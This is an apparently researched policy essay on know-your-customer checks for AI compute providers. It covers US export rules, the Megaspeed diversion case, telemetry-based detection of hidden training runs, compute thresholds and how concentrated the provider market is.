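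The AI Diffusion Rule, which used the same unit, would have let exporters send a single recipient up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes these as "low amounts of compute" that posed no significant risk to national security. Under the new rule, less than half as much counts as significant. The two figures are compatible only because the limits depend on who receives the compute, and the earlier allowance was not for Chinese companies.

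### Megaspeed and the customer behind the customer

A test based on headquarters and parent companies works if the provider can identify them. The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, shows how difficult that can be. US officials suspect that it passed chips on to China, though press reports about the case go well beyond what investigators have confirmed.

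The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring for diverted chips detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. All this comes from a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November 2026.

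Singapore's police investigated suspected false declarations about server purchases, a case that bears directly on customer checks. They found too little evidence that Huang had committed an offence, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed. The Singapore government says she had been its chief executive, its chairwoman and one of its key controllers. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025 and its business is "legitimate and lawful". Investigations of the company and six other people continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

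Megaspeed's ownership history comes from press reports. Thairath Online, a Thai news site, reports that Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. 7Road sold it to a company in the British Virgin Islands, which sold it in November 2023 to a Singaporean shell company with a Singaporean owner. Four days later, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner. It reportedly had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. Tom's Hardware, citing a *New York Times* investigation, reports that Megaspeed committed in 2024 to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips. A letter that Senator Cotton's office published in October 2025 repeats further allegations, including that Megaspeed's offices were nearly empty and that US officials found chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Nvidia has denied that Megaspeed has any ties to China.

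If the reported history is right, a provider applying the headquarters test in 2024 would have found a Singaporean company with a Singaporean parent. Nobody would have needed to forge a document, because 7Road had sold its stake. The company's finances might have given the provider pause. A company with $5.7 million in cash does not usually order $2 billion worth of chips, and funding from an unclear source was one of the risk factors on Egan and Heim's list. The police finding concerns who controls the company, which any customer check would also cover. Huang's own account of that was inaccurate, but it took an official investigation to establish this.

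A further difficulty is that Megaspeed was both Nvidia's customer and a compute provider with customers of its own. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports a suspicion that it sold Chinese companies remote access to its chips. Under a KYC scheme, Megaspeed would have been responsible for checking those companies. Nvidia could have asked for a list of them, but it would have had to rely on Megaspeed's answer. Renting to Chinese companies may also have been legal. Under the opinions of 2009 and 2014 it generally was, whereas sending the chips to China without a licence was illegal. Officials have so far mentioned possible export violations and diverted chips, but have not said whether Megaspeed rented chips to Chinese companies or sent them to China.

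Other cases also involve a difference between the buyer on paper and the real user. Singapore charged three men with fraud in March 2025, in cases that reports linked to the transfer of Nvidia chips to China, according to Fortune (2025). Prosecutors say the men misled server suppliers about who would receive the machines. The US departments count seventeen defendants in six smuggling investigations under the current administration. These are charges, and they mostly concern physical chips, but a false end user is just as useful to someone who wants to rent computing power. So far, investigators have exposed these intermediaries by following the hardware, and the sellers' own checks have played little visible part.

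The November rule partly addresses this problem by relying less on the customer's papers. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion there. Megaspeed would need licensed chips today even if its ownership were beyond doubt. The rule exempts companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent, provided that the exporter files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). This seems a reasonable compromise for the five countries, although the exemption again depends on who really owns a company. An intermediary can also move to a country not on the list. The Commerce Department says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements.

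### A check on who, not on what

The US government cannot tell from any of this whether a training run is dangerous. A provider has to find out where its customer and the customer's parent company are based, but not what the model will be able to do, whether the developer has tested it or how securely the developer will store it. For example, a hospital group in Shanghai that rents 1,000 H100s in Finland to train a model on X-rays needs a provider with a licence, while a British start-up that rents 50,000 in the same building to train a frontier model does not, even if it has no safety staff.

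The bureau would answer that the rule is meant to keep American chips from supporting foreign armies and intelligence services, and that a customer's home country is relevant evidence for that purpose. The difficulty arises only if one treats the rule as a KYC scheme for dangerous AI. Larkfield, the invented Delaware company, could have rented its 20,000 H100s in Virginia without ever coming under the rule, even if its 40% investor had been Chinese.

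Larkfield would escape partly because its chips were in the United States. The licence requirement applies when somebody exports a chip or passes it on abroad, not when an American cloud company buys one and uses it at home. Chinese companies can also benefit from this, and *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has let them use Nvidia hardware in American data centres under both Biden and Trump. Oddly, a Chinese company now faces a stricter check in Finland than in Virginia, even though the US government could inspect the building in Virginia. The unfinished proposal of 2024 would have made the Virginia provider identify the company and report its training runs.

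The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, could close the gap. It would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control remote access to chips as well as the chips themselves, so the location of the data centre would matter less. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate appears not to have passed it. Even if it became law, the department would still have to write the rules, and because the bill is about foreign adversaries, it would not make anyone check a customer like Larkfield.

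### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The EU's AI Act regulates large training runs by placing duties on the developer. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as one that may pose a systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also assess the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties address danger much more directly than anything in the American rule, and they apply whether the developer rents or owns its chips. But the Act does not require the cloud company to identify the developer or report the run, so if the developer fails to notify the Commission, no one else is obliged to.

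The UK has no comparable duty on either side. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would regulate the security of large data centres but not whom they serve.

China already checks the identity of cloud customers for other reasons. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to obtain users' real identities for services such as internet access and domain registration, and the big Chinese cloud companies ask for an identity card or business licence before renting anything to a customer. This covers far more people than Egan and Heim's scheme would, including students renting one small server. However, the check only establishes the customer's name, and it works the same way whether the customer is hosting a blog or training a model on ten thousand chips.

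## What a provider can see, and whether it reveals risky training

Larkfield's provider had only two clues, the size of the order and a load that never dropped at night. Real providers have more information. Heim and colleagues interviewed six of them between October 2023 and February 2024 and read the privacy policies of several. They found that providers already have most of the data a regulator might want, because they need it to send bills and keep their machines running.

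### From the bill down to the chip

The data run from coarse to fine, and the finer they are, the more they show about what the chips are doing.

| Level | Examples | Do providers have it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Bill | Type and number of chips, hours booked | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines, traffic to and from the internet | Yes | Partly, by changing how the job runs, probably at a cost in speed |
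| Machine | How busy each chip is, how fast it reads its memory | Some do | Partly, at a similar cost |
| The job itself | Code, training data, model weights | No | Not applicable |

The customer's identity is the easiest item on this list to fake, and the bill is the hardest, because a customer who wants to use 10,000 chips has to order that many.

Providers leave out the last row by design, because a developer's code, data and weights are trade secrets and few developers would rent machines from a company that read them. Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing might solve this problem. A sealed part of the chip runs the job and issues a signed statement about it, so a customer could prove that it had used a certain dataset without showing the data to anyone. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cites that work and estimates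 that building the technology into AI chips and servers would take two to four years.

Finer measurements can also compromise privacy. Reading a chip's power once a second reveals little. But *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) lists studies in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's architecture and weights, and others that reconstructed users' text from a model's internal routing. A provider that measured its customers' chips in enough detail could therefore obtain private information it had promised not to look at.

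### How a bill becomes a compute estimate

A provider can fill in the formula for total FLOP from its own bill and the manufacturer's published peak speed. For 1,000 H100s over 90 days, at 40% of their peak, the result is

1,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7,776,000 s ≈ 3×10^24 FLOP

The 40% is an assumption, and the total would be 2.3×10^24 at 30% or 3.9×10^24 at 50%. The doubling of speed with 8-bit numbers matters more, because the bill doesn't show which format the customer used. Specialists' figures also vary by about this much. Heim and colleagues write that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s 90 days at 34% of peak, but the formula gives 1.6×10^26 for that many chips, so they may have assumed a slower version of the H100 or allowed a margin. A twofold error is tolerable if a customer is far above or below a threshold, as most are.

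The provider can narrow the estimate by measuring how much work its chips do instead of assuming it. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they have executed, and traffic to and from a chip's memory gives another indication. Power consumption is a rougher guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work a chip does.

Both methods give only an upper limit on the compute used in any one training run, since a customer may divide its chip-hours among many jobs. The limit can still rule out larger runs. For example, a customer that has rented 3×10^24 FLOP in total cannot have trained a model of 10^25 FLOP on those chips.

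Developers can also calculate the figure from the size of their model and the amount of training data, both of which they know. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act (2025) cover both methods, and the news site PPC Land reports two of their examples. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5×10^22 FLOP. Another model, trained for 370,000 H100-hours, used 6.5×10^23 FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at about half their peak speed.

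A provider can't use the model-based method because it knows neither of the numbers the method requires. But a regulator could compare the developer's figure with the provider's. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, lists agreement between the two methods as one possible way to verify what a developer declares. If a developer reported 8×10^24 FLOP, but the computing power its provider billed for could have performed 4×10^25, someone would have to explain the difference, which might come from failed experiments or a second model.

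### A test with three measurements

Next the provider has to decide whether a job is training, which is called workload classification. Seferis and Fist designed their test as a step towards detecting runs that a developer splits across several accounts or providers, but it also works on a single job.

The provider first asks the customer what the job is. If the customer says "training", that settles it. Otherwise the provider compares three quantities with thresholds:

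- the total number of operations, with a suggested threshold of 10^24
- the number of operations per second
- the bandwidth between machines, meaning how much data they can pass to each other per second

A job counts as "training" if all three reach their thresholds, "potentially training" if one or two do, and "non-training" if none do.

The threshold for total operations is 10^24, a hundredth of the figure in President Biden's executive order, so that the test also catches the parts of a divided run. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40% of peak would reach it in 29 days. Seferis and Fist don't put a number on the speed threshold, but they want it low enough that training a frontier model below it would take three or four years. They assume that no developer would wait longer than about 18 months, since by then competitors would have overtaken the model. For a run of 10^26 operations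 to take three years, the threshold would have to be about 10^18 operations per second, or some 2,600 H100s at 40% of peak. The bandwidth threshold should match the connections between the best current chips.

The test deliberately errs towards false alarms, because Seferis and Fist would rather inspect a harmless job than miss a dangerous one. They expect the burden to be bearable because so few companies can afford frontier training. Few can, but the test also covers much smaller jobs. If "bandwidth" means the speed of the connection rather than the traffic on it, a university group that rents two modern servers for an afternoon counts as "potentially training".

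Larkfield's first order would have been classified as training, even while the company said it was translating, because it came to 4×10^25 operations on a fast network. That warning would have been useful, but a company that really did run a translation service on the same cluster could easily have received the same result. The test mostly shows that a customer could be training a large model, and the provider then has to find out whether it is.

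The harm a false alarm does depends on how the provider responds. Heim and colleagues (including Fist, an author of both papers) think that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A telephone call from the provider would do much less harm. They suggest that the provider collect the customer's declaration, run an automatic classifier on the data, and look more closely where the classifier is unsure. It seems sensible to use the three-way test in the same way.

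### Can disguise only add?

A customer who wants to hide a training run will try to make it look like something else. Seferis and Fist argue that this can't defeat their test, because disguise "must necessarily be additive". The customer can add fake activity, such as false internet traffic that makes the job look like a public service. But the training still needs the same operations, speed and bandwidth, so the fake activity can only raise the measurements.

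This is convincing for the total number of operations, because training a given model by a given method takes a certain amount of arithmetic, and padding doesn't reduce it. When Gargiulo and Kulp recently tried four kinds of disguise on a real chip, training slowed by between 28% and 69%, so a disguised run would need more chip-hours and cost more.

Speed is different because a customer can train more slowly. Seferis and Fist answer that a model that takes three years to train is out of date by the time it is finished. This works if the only worry is frontier models, but it doesn't help against someone who would be content with a model three years behind the frontier.

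Bandwidth is the weakest of the three thresholds because low-communication training could get below it. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut the traffic between groups of machines about 500-fold, but they point out that these used only four servers with eight chips each. They argue that a frontier run's remaining traffic would still be large and regular enough to notice, but concede that their method would fail if training with almost no exchange of data became practical at scale. For a single job, though, low bandwidth only changes the verdict from "training" to "potentially training". A customer would have to get below all three thresholds to escape detection, which is a strength of the design.

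A bigger gap in the argument is that it shows a large training run can't look small, but not that anyone can distinguish it from other large jobs. A company with a popular chatbot legitimately exceeds the thresholds every day. If it moved a quarter of its chips to an undeclared training run, its total computing use, speed and bandwidth might hardly change. To catch that, a provider has to recognise training from its pattern. Seferis and Fist ran no experiments on whether a provider can do this, and nobody has publicly tried their design on a frontier workload.

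### What researchers have measured

When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, the best result came from a research cluster at MIT, where classifiers identified which of ten model architectures an AI job used with 95% accuracy. The researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, and nobody was trying to fool the classifiers. As late as April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated workload classification as deployable only where customers cooperate, because nobody had systematically tested it against deliberate evasion. Several such tests appeared between June and November.

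Methods for telling training from inference rely on physical differences between the two. Inference uses only a forward pass, which turns an input into an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, and then an update that makes those changes. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests a classifier that uses nine readings Nvidia chips already provide once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. Collecting them doesn't slow the job down or reveal its contents. Over 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, the classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It missed about 1% of training and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work.

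Even with a false-alarm rate of three per cent, most alarms could be false, because training may be rare among the jobs a provider checks. Suppose it checks 1,000 jobs, of which ten are training. If the same error rates held, it would catch all ten or nearly all, but it would also flag about 30 other jobs, so three out of four alarms would be false. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the user can adjust the classifier. A regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms, while a cloud company would probably want fewer.

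The researchers then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. The classifier detected every case that used a kind of disguise it had already seen. It averaged 95% against kinds it had not seen, but detection fell to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases, where the evader knew how the classifier worked. Training spread over several chips was easier to detect, at 99.6% or more, because communication between the chips revealed it. This is encouraging for compute providers because frontier models are trained on many chips.

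Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders have a structural advantage, because training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, and no disguise can remove the difference. But a provider measures energy without knowing the number of tokens, so from total energy use alone, a training job may look like an inference job that processes three times as much text. The extra energy makes a training job expensive to hide, but its pattern of energy use over time reveals it.

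Gargiulo and Kulp found a clear example of such a pattern in the power use of one H200, a successor to the H100. They clamped a probe around its power cable and recorded five seconds at a time while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of job. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The update at the end of each training step was the easiest part to recognise, because the chip draws less power while it waits for data from memory. With an extra rule to detect this dip, the classifier caught at least 98% of even the best-disguised training.

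An external probe is useful for inspecting companies that train on their own chips, which customer checks don't cover. A cloud provider controls its machines and can normally trust their readings, but a company using its own chips could send a regulator made-up readings. It would find it much harder to interfere with an inspector's probe. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores another approach for untrusted machines, inferring how heavily a chip is working from small delays in its timing and memory.

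Putting a probe on each of 100,000 chips would be impractical, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether one meter for a whole building is enough. In a large training run, all the chips calculate together and then exchange results together, about once a second, so the building's power rises and falls in the same rhythm. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs and wrongly flagged 1% of inference. The best disguise tested hid training in most five-minute stretches, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small trials, training an equally good model with that disguise also took between 93% and 267% more compute.

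These percentages come from simulated power data, not a real data centre. The meter detects a rhythm in power use, so other machinery with a similar cycle also triggers it.

The most promising customer check may be to compare a job with what the customer declared, rather than to look for training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that an H200 drew while idle and while running a model, then flagged any departure from that recording. The check detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours. It needed no examples of training or of ways to disguise it. However, if training was already going on when somebody made the recording, the check treats training as normal and doesn't flag it. A cloud provider could reduce that risk by making the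 recording itself with standard software, though real services vary more than the small model in Kimpson's experiment.

A provider can't reliably tell training from inference by the precision of the numbers used. People sometimes assume that training needs higher precision, but Scher and Thiergart (2025) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers. They are more hopeful about monitoring whether the weights in a chip's memory keep changing, since only training changes them, and estimate that this could be feasible within three years.

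The largest machine in any of the physical tests had eight chips, while a frontier cluster has tens or hundreds of thousands. A huge run may be easier to detect because it has a steady load and a regular pattern of communication. But reinforcement learning may be harder to detect, because the model spends much of its time producing answers, which is inference, and updates its weights in between. Rahman and Tajdari's undisguised training runs were mainly ordinary supervised training and fine-tuning, so their 98% figure is weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

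### What a correct verdict is worth

Suppose a provider correctly determines that a customer has trained a model with 3×10^25 FLOP. To conclude from this that the model is risky, one has to assume that more compute makes a model more capable, and that a more capable model is more dangerous.

Good evidence supports the first assumption, at least on average. For years, developers who trained larger models on more data got better performance, and the improvement was regular enough to predict. Compute also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model, and an outsider can check it without seeing any secrets. It also combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples "into a single number", according to the Commission's guidelines as PPC Land quotes them.

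The second assumption holds less well. A capable model can help a criminal more than a weak one can, but the harm also depends on things that a customer's bill doesn't show: who can use the model, what the developer has trained it to refuse, and how well the developer protects the weights.

Legislators have used compute as a proxy for risk anyway. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's duties for models that may pose a systemic risk start at 10^25. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a legal blog, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

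In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 within months, so a rule meant for the most advanced models would apply to many ordinary ones. Erben and colleagues had recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, as Ansari notes. The Commission made reviewing it a priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, appears to have left the threshold unchanged.

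The opposite criticism is that a fixed threshold becomes too high as algorithms improve, which Egan and Heim already gave as a reason to lower it over time. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that took 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 would take about 4×10^23 three years later, and 1,000 H100s could train it in 11 days. If 10^25 marked a dangerous level of capability in 2023, it is far too high now. A single threshold cannot both keep the list of models short, which requires raising it, and keep track of what they can do, which requires lowering it.

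Small specialised models are a problem even without progress in algorithms. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which a specialised dataset improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. To account for this, President Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A provider could not have applied that rule by itself, because it can see that 1,000 H100s were busy for three days but not whether the data was genomes or ordinary text.

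Erben and colleagues want to count all the computation that contributes to changing the final model's parameters, with specific exceptions, so that a rule does not miss reinforcement learning. A provider that adds up chip-hours includes this computation automatically, which gives this crude measure an advantage over a refined one. It has no such advantage with distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model inherits some of the large one's ability, but the developer's chip-hours do not include the compute that produced this ability, because somebody else used it, possibly years earlier.

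A developer can also make a model more capable after training has finished. Goemans and colleagues describe a model with only 4 billion parameters that matched OpenAI's much more capable o3-mini on reasoning tasks by generating many attempts at an answer and combining them. Tools can help too. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and it found a previously unknown security flaw in real software. In such cases the extra compute is used for inference, which a training threshold excludes by definition. Goemans and colleagues accept that these methods have limits and that the underlying model still matters, so they want to keep controls on models and add others.

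The cheapest way to get a dangerous model may take hardly any compute. Seferis and Fist point out that anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and remove its safety training at little cost. On a provider's bill, this would look like any other small fine-tuning job.

Defenders of thresholds can accept nearly all of this. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which officials can then examine by other means, and adjusting the threshold regularly so that it keeps doing this. They don't claim that danger begins at 10^25 FLOP. EU law already allows for errors in both directions. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model lacks the "high-impact capabilities" that the Act presumes it to have, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a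 model below the threshold if it turns out to have those capabilities.

The threshold is defensible as a first filter for models that are expensive to train, and a provider's records are good evidence of whether a model crosses it. It is much less useful for distilled, specialised or modified models, which can be dangerous without being expensive. Someone also has to carry out the second step of testing the model, which the Commission can now do in the EU.

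## Whether a few large providers are the natural control point

KYC proposals make compute providers responsible for applying the threshold. They assume, as Seferis and Fist state explicitly, that fewer than ten cloud providers can run the training of a frontier model. The chips are expensive, the data centres need scarce electricity and only a handful of companies can maintain a cluster large enough for this training, so other developers typically rent computing power.

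For a check on customers to catch every frontier run, all of the following would have to be true:

- Only a few organisations can host a frontier run.
- The regulator knows which organisations they are.
- A developer can train a frontier model only as a customer of one of them.

Seferis and Fist write that the precise number of providers "is not significant". That seems right if they all report to one office, because an office that can read nine reports can also read thirty. Missing a provider is a much bigger problem than having many to track, since a developer could avoid the check by using any capable provider the regulator had missed.

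### How many companies could host a frontier run

The answer depends on the size of the run and on how long the developer is willing to wait. Seferis and Fist give about 100 days as the typical length of a frontier run, well short of their 18-month limit. At 40% of peak speed, the developer would need roughly this many H100s:

| Size of the training run | Finished in 100 days | Finished in 18 months |
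|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 5,300 |
| 5×10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 145,000 | 26,000 |

In June 2026 Epoch AI listed the capacity of several dozen large sites in H100-equivalents. Six companies had at least one site above 145,000: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX, which bought xAI earlier in the year. Four more had a site big enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP at the same pace: CoreWeave, Fluidstack, Nscale and Alibaba. The list was far from complete. Many more companies could afford the 5,300 H100s that a patient developer would need, which cost about $180 million at the chip's release price.

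So "fewer than ten" looks right as the number of companies that can host a training run the size of Grok 4's, but it is already doubtful for a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. The number that can host the largest runs may stay small for years because those runs keep growing, but the number that can exceed a fixed threshold rises as chips get faster and companies buy more of them.

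Counting each site separately also understates how much compute one owner can combine. Google holds around 25% of all AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, but spreads it over more than a dozen large sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Google reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 across several of its sites.

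### More providers, but no less concentration

By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Pilz and colleagues found that the private sector's share of AI supercomputer performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell. Their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity and probably misses more private systems than public ones, so the real shift may have been larger.

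The cloud market as a whole is about as concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimates that Amazon had 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Their combined share of 61% was almost unchanged from a year earlier, because Google gained the three points that Amazon lost. But this spending also pays for websites and ordinary databases, so it is only an indirect measure of who rents out AI chips.

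Meanwhile, the number of small providers has grown quickly. Many of them are neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out chips for AI. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) tracked 209 companies that rent out such chips, up from 169 half a year earlier and 124 in October 2024. Neoclouds took in $9 billion in the last quarter of 2025, more than triple the figure a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026).

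Most of these companies could not host a frontier run. Nanos and colleagues reviewed 84 of them and found only 37 good enough to recommend. Some first installed Slurm, the standard program for scheduling jobs on a cluster, about a week before handing over a machine for testing. But the exceptions are growing fast. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, has 850 megawatts of active capacity, and Epoch AI thinks it probably owned more compute than xAI at the end of 2025. A 2023 list of frontier hosts, like Egan and Heim's five examples, would have left out both companies.

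### Whether the regulator would know them all

A building that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide, but finding it doesn't show who owns the chips inside. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that its public database covered 44% of global AI compute, across 86 sites, as of September 2026. One site on the June list, DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Malaysia, had about 280,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run as large as Grok 4's in under two months. The list doesn't name the owner or user of those chips. For another site, VNET's Bayin Ulanqab, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records a change of chip owner from VNET to "ByteDance (speculative)".

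Unlike Epoch AI, a government can order the operator of a building on its territory to answer questions. It has no such power over buildings in other countries, so the regulator's list is likely to cover domestic buildings well but have gaps for foreign ones.

Resale is a problem even between domestic companies. Microsoft rents some of its compute from neoclouds and then rents it out to its own customers. When CoreWeave checks Microsoft's identity, it doesn't learn who is training a model on the chips. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, CoreWeave would look into Microsoft's customers, but it would be simpler to make Microsoft responsible, since it has the contract with the developer. Either approach would work as long as the rule makes clear which company must make the check. Otherwise, each may assume that the other has done it.

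The word "provider" is also getting harder to define. Synergy now counts Anthropic among the ten largest cloud companies, with 2% of the market, and OpenAI among the top twenty. Both sell access to their models but own very little of the hardware the models run on. A rule for "cloud companies" could require Anthropic to check its customers while Amazon checks Anthropic. Egan and Heim avoid this by applying the duty to check customers to companies with enough chips for a customer to exceed the threshold.

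### Developers that own their chips

A developer can avoid being a computing provider's customer by buying its own chips, without needing the pools of small contributors that Kryś and colleagues describe. The five largest data centres in Epoch AI's database include one that only its owner uses and two that the owner shares with other developers.

| Site | Owner | Users | Whom a customer check would cover |
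|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor (a coding tool) | Anthropic and Cursor |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | Nobody |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | OpenAI |

The order of the top two is uncertain. Epoch AI's ranking of 6 November listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts of power capacity, behind New Carlisle, while the database lists it first, at 1,246 megawatts.

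A check that covers only outside customers would have missed around half of the compute used at the end of 2025 by the five developers that KYC proposals are most concerned with. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.00 million and xAI 0.62 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while the other three mostly use chips that belong to their own company. Those three account for 3.2 million of the 6.1 million total, or 52%. The individual estimates are rough (Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million), and Meta also rents some capacity.

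The proportion could change in either direction. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in investing in their own chips, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026. In the other direction, SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. If Google trained a model on SpaceX's chips, SpaceX would have to check Google as a customer, but no provider would have to do so if Google trained the same model in its own data centre, even though the model would pose the same danger.

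The government doesn't need a customer check to know that Google, Meta and SpaceX develop AI. But when a company trains in its own data centre, as Meta does at Prometheus, it has the only records, so the government can't compare the developer's figures with a provider's.

Duties on the developer, such as those in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, still apply. But Ansari points out that the EU, the US and the UK have relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, without an independent technical way to verify them. The EU's power to demand access to a model doesn't help the Commission find a second model that the developer never declared.

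Chip sales records provide an outside check on how much hardware an owner has. The Commerce Department used this method when it asked Nvidia for details of its sales to Megaspeed, and Epoch AI bases its ownership estimates partly on what chip companies disclose about their sales. But Nvidia's sales records do not cover the TPUs that Google designs itself, which make up about three quarters of Google's compute and close to a fifth of all the compute sold since 2022. A regulator would have to ask Broadcom, which supplies them. Manufacturers also often deliver chips to a company that assembles servers, and may not record who finally installs them. Even complete sales records would give only an upper limit on what an owner could train, because they do not separate training from the search, advertising and recommendation systems that Google and Meta run on the same kinds of chip.

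### Providers and chips in other countries

A rule for providers binds only those that the government can punish, which puts the United States in an unusually strong position. Pilz and colleagues found that about 75% of the AI supercomputer performance in their dataset was in the US in March 2025 and 15% in China. The European Union had the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, so an EU rule for providers on its territory would have covered very little. These shares are old by the industry's standards. The American systems in the dataset totalled 850,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 alone to pass 1.1 million in July 2026.

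Pilz and colleagues warn that a system's location does not determine who owns or uses it. Oracle runs a large site at Batam in Indonesia, which a US rule for American companies could cover. In the United Arab Emirates, an American developer will be the customer of a foreign provider, because the Emirati company G42 is building a site for OpenAI. The site is planned to have 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million in 2028. The US could require customer checks as a condition of exporting the chips, as it did in January 2026 for certain chips going to China. The November rule on foreign data centres also relies on controlling the chips, but it concerns Chinese customers and would not make G42 check OpenAI.

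Many more such providers may appear, because governments outside the US want computing power at home. Projects that these governments support or arrange made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Epoch AI notes that companies rather than states seem to own most of these projects, so they would be ordinary providers except that another country makes their rules.

The US has no leverage over chips that contain no American technology and are bought by companies that do no business in the US. China is moving towards that position. Alibaba has 4% of the world cloud market, and Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and the three big Chinese telecoms companies have about 1% each. Huawei has built an AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with its own Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

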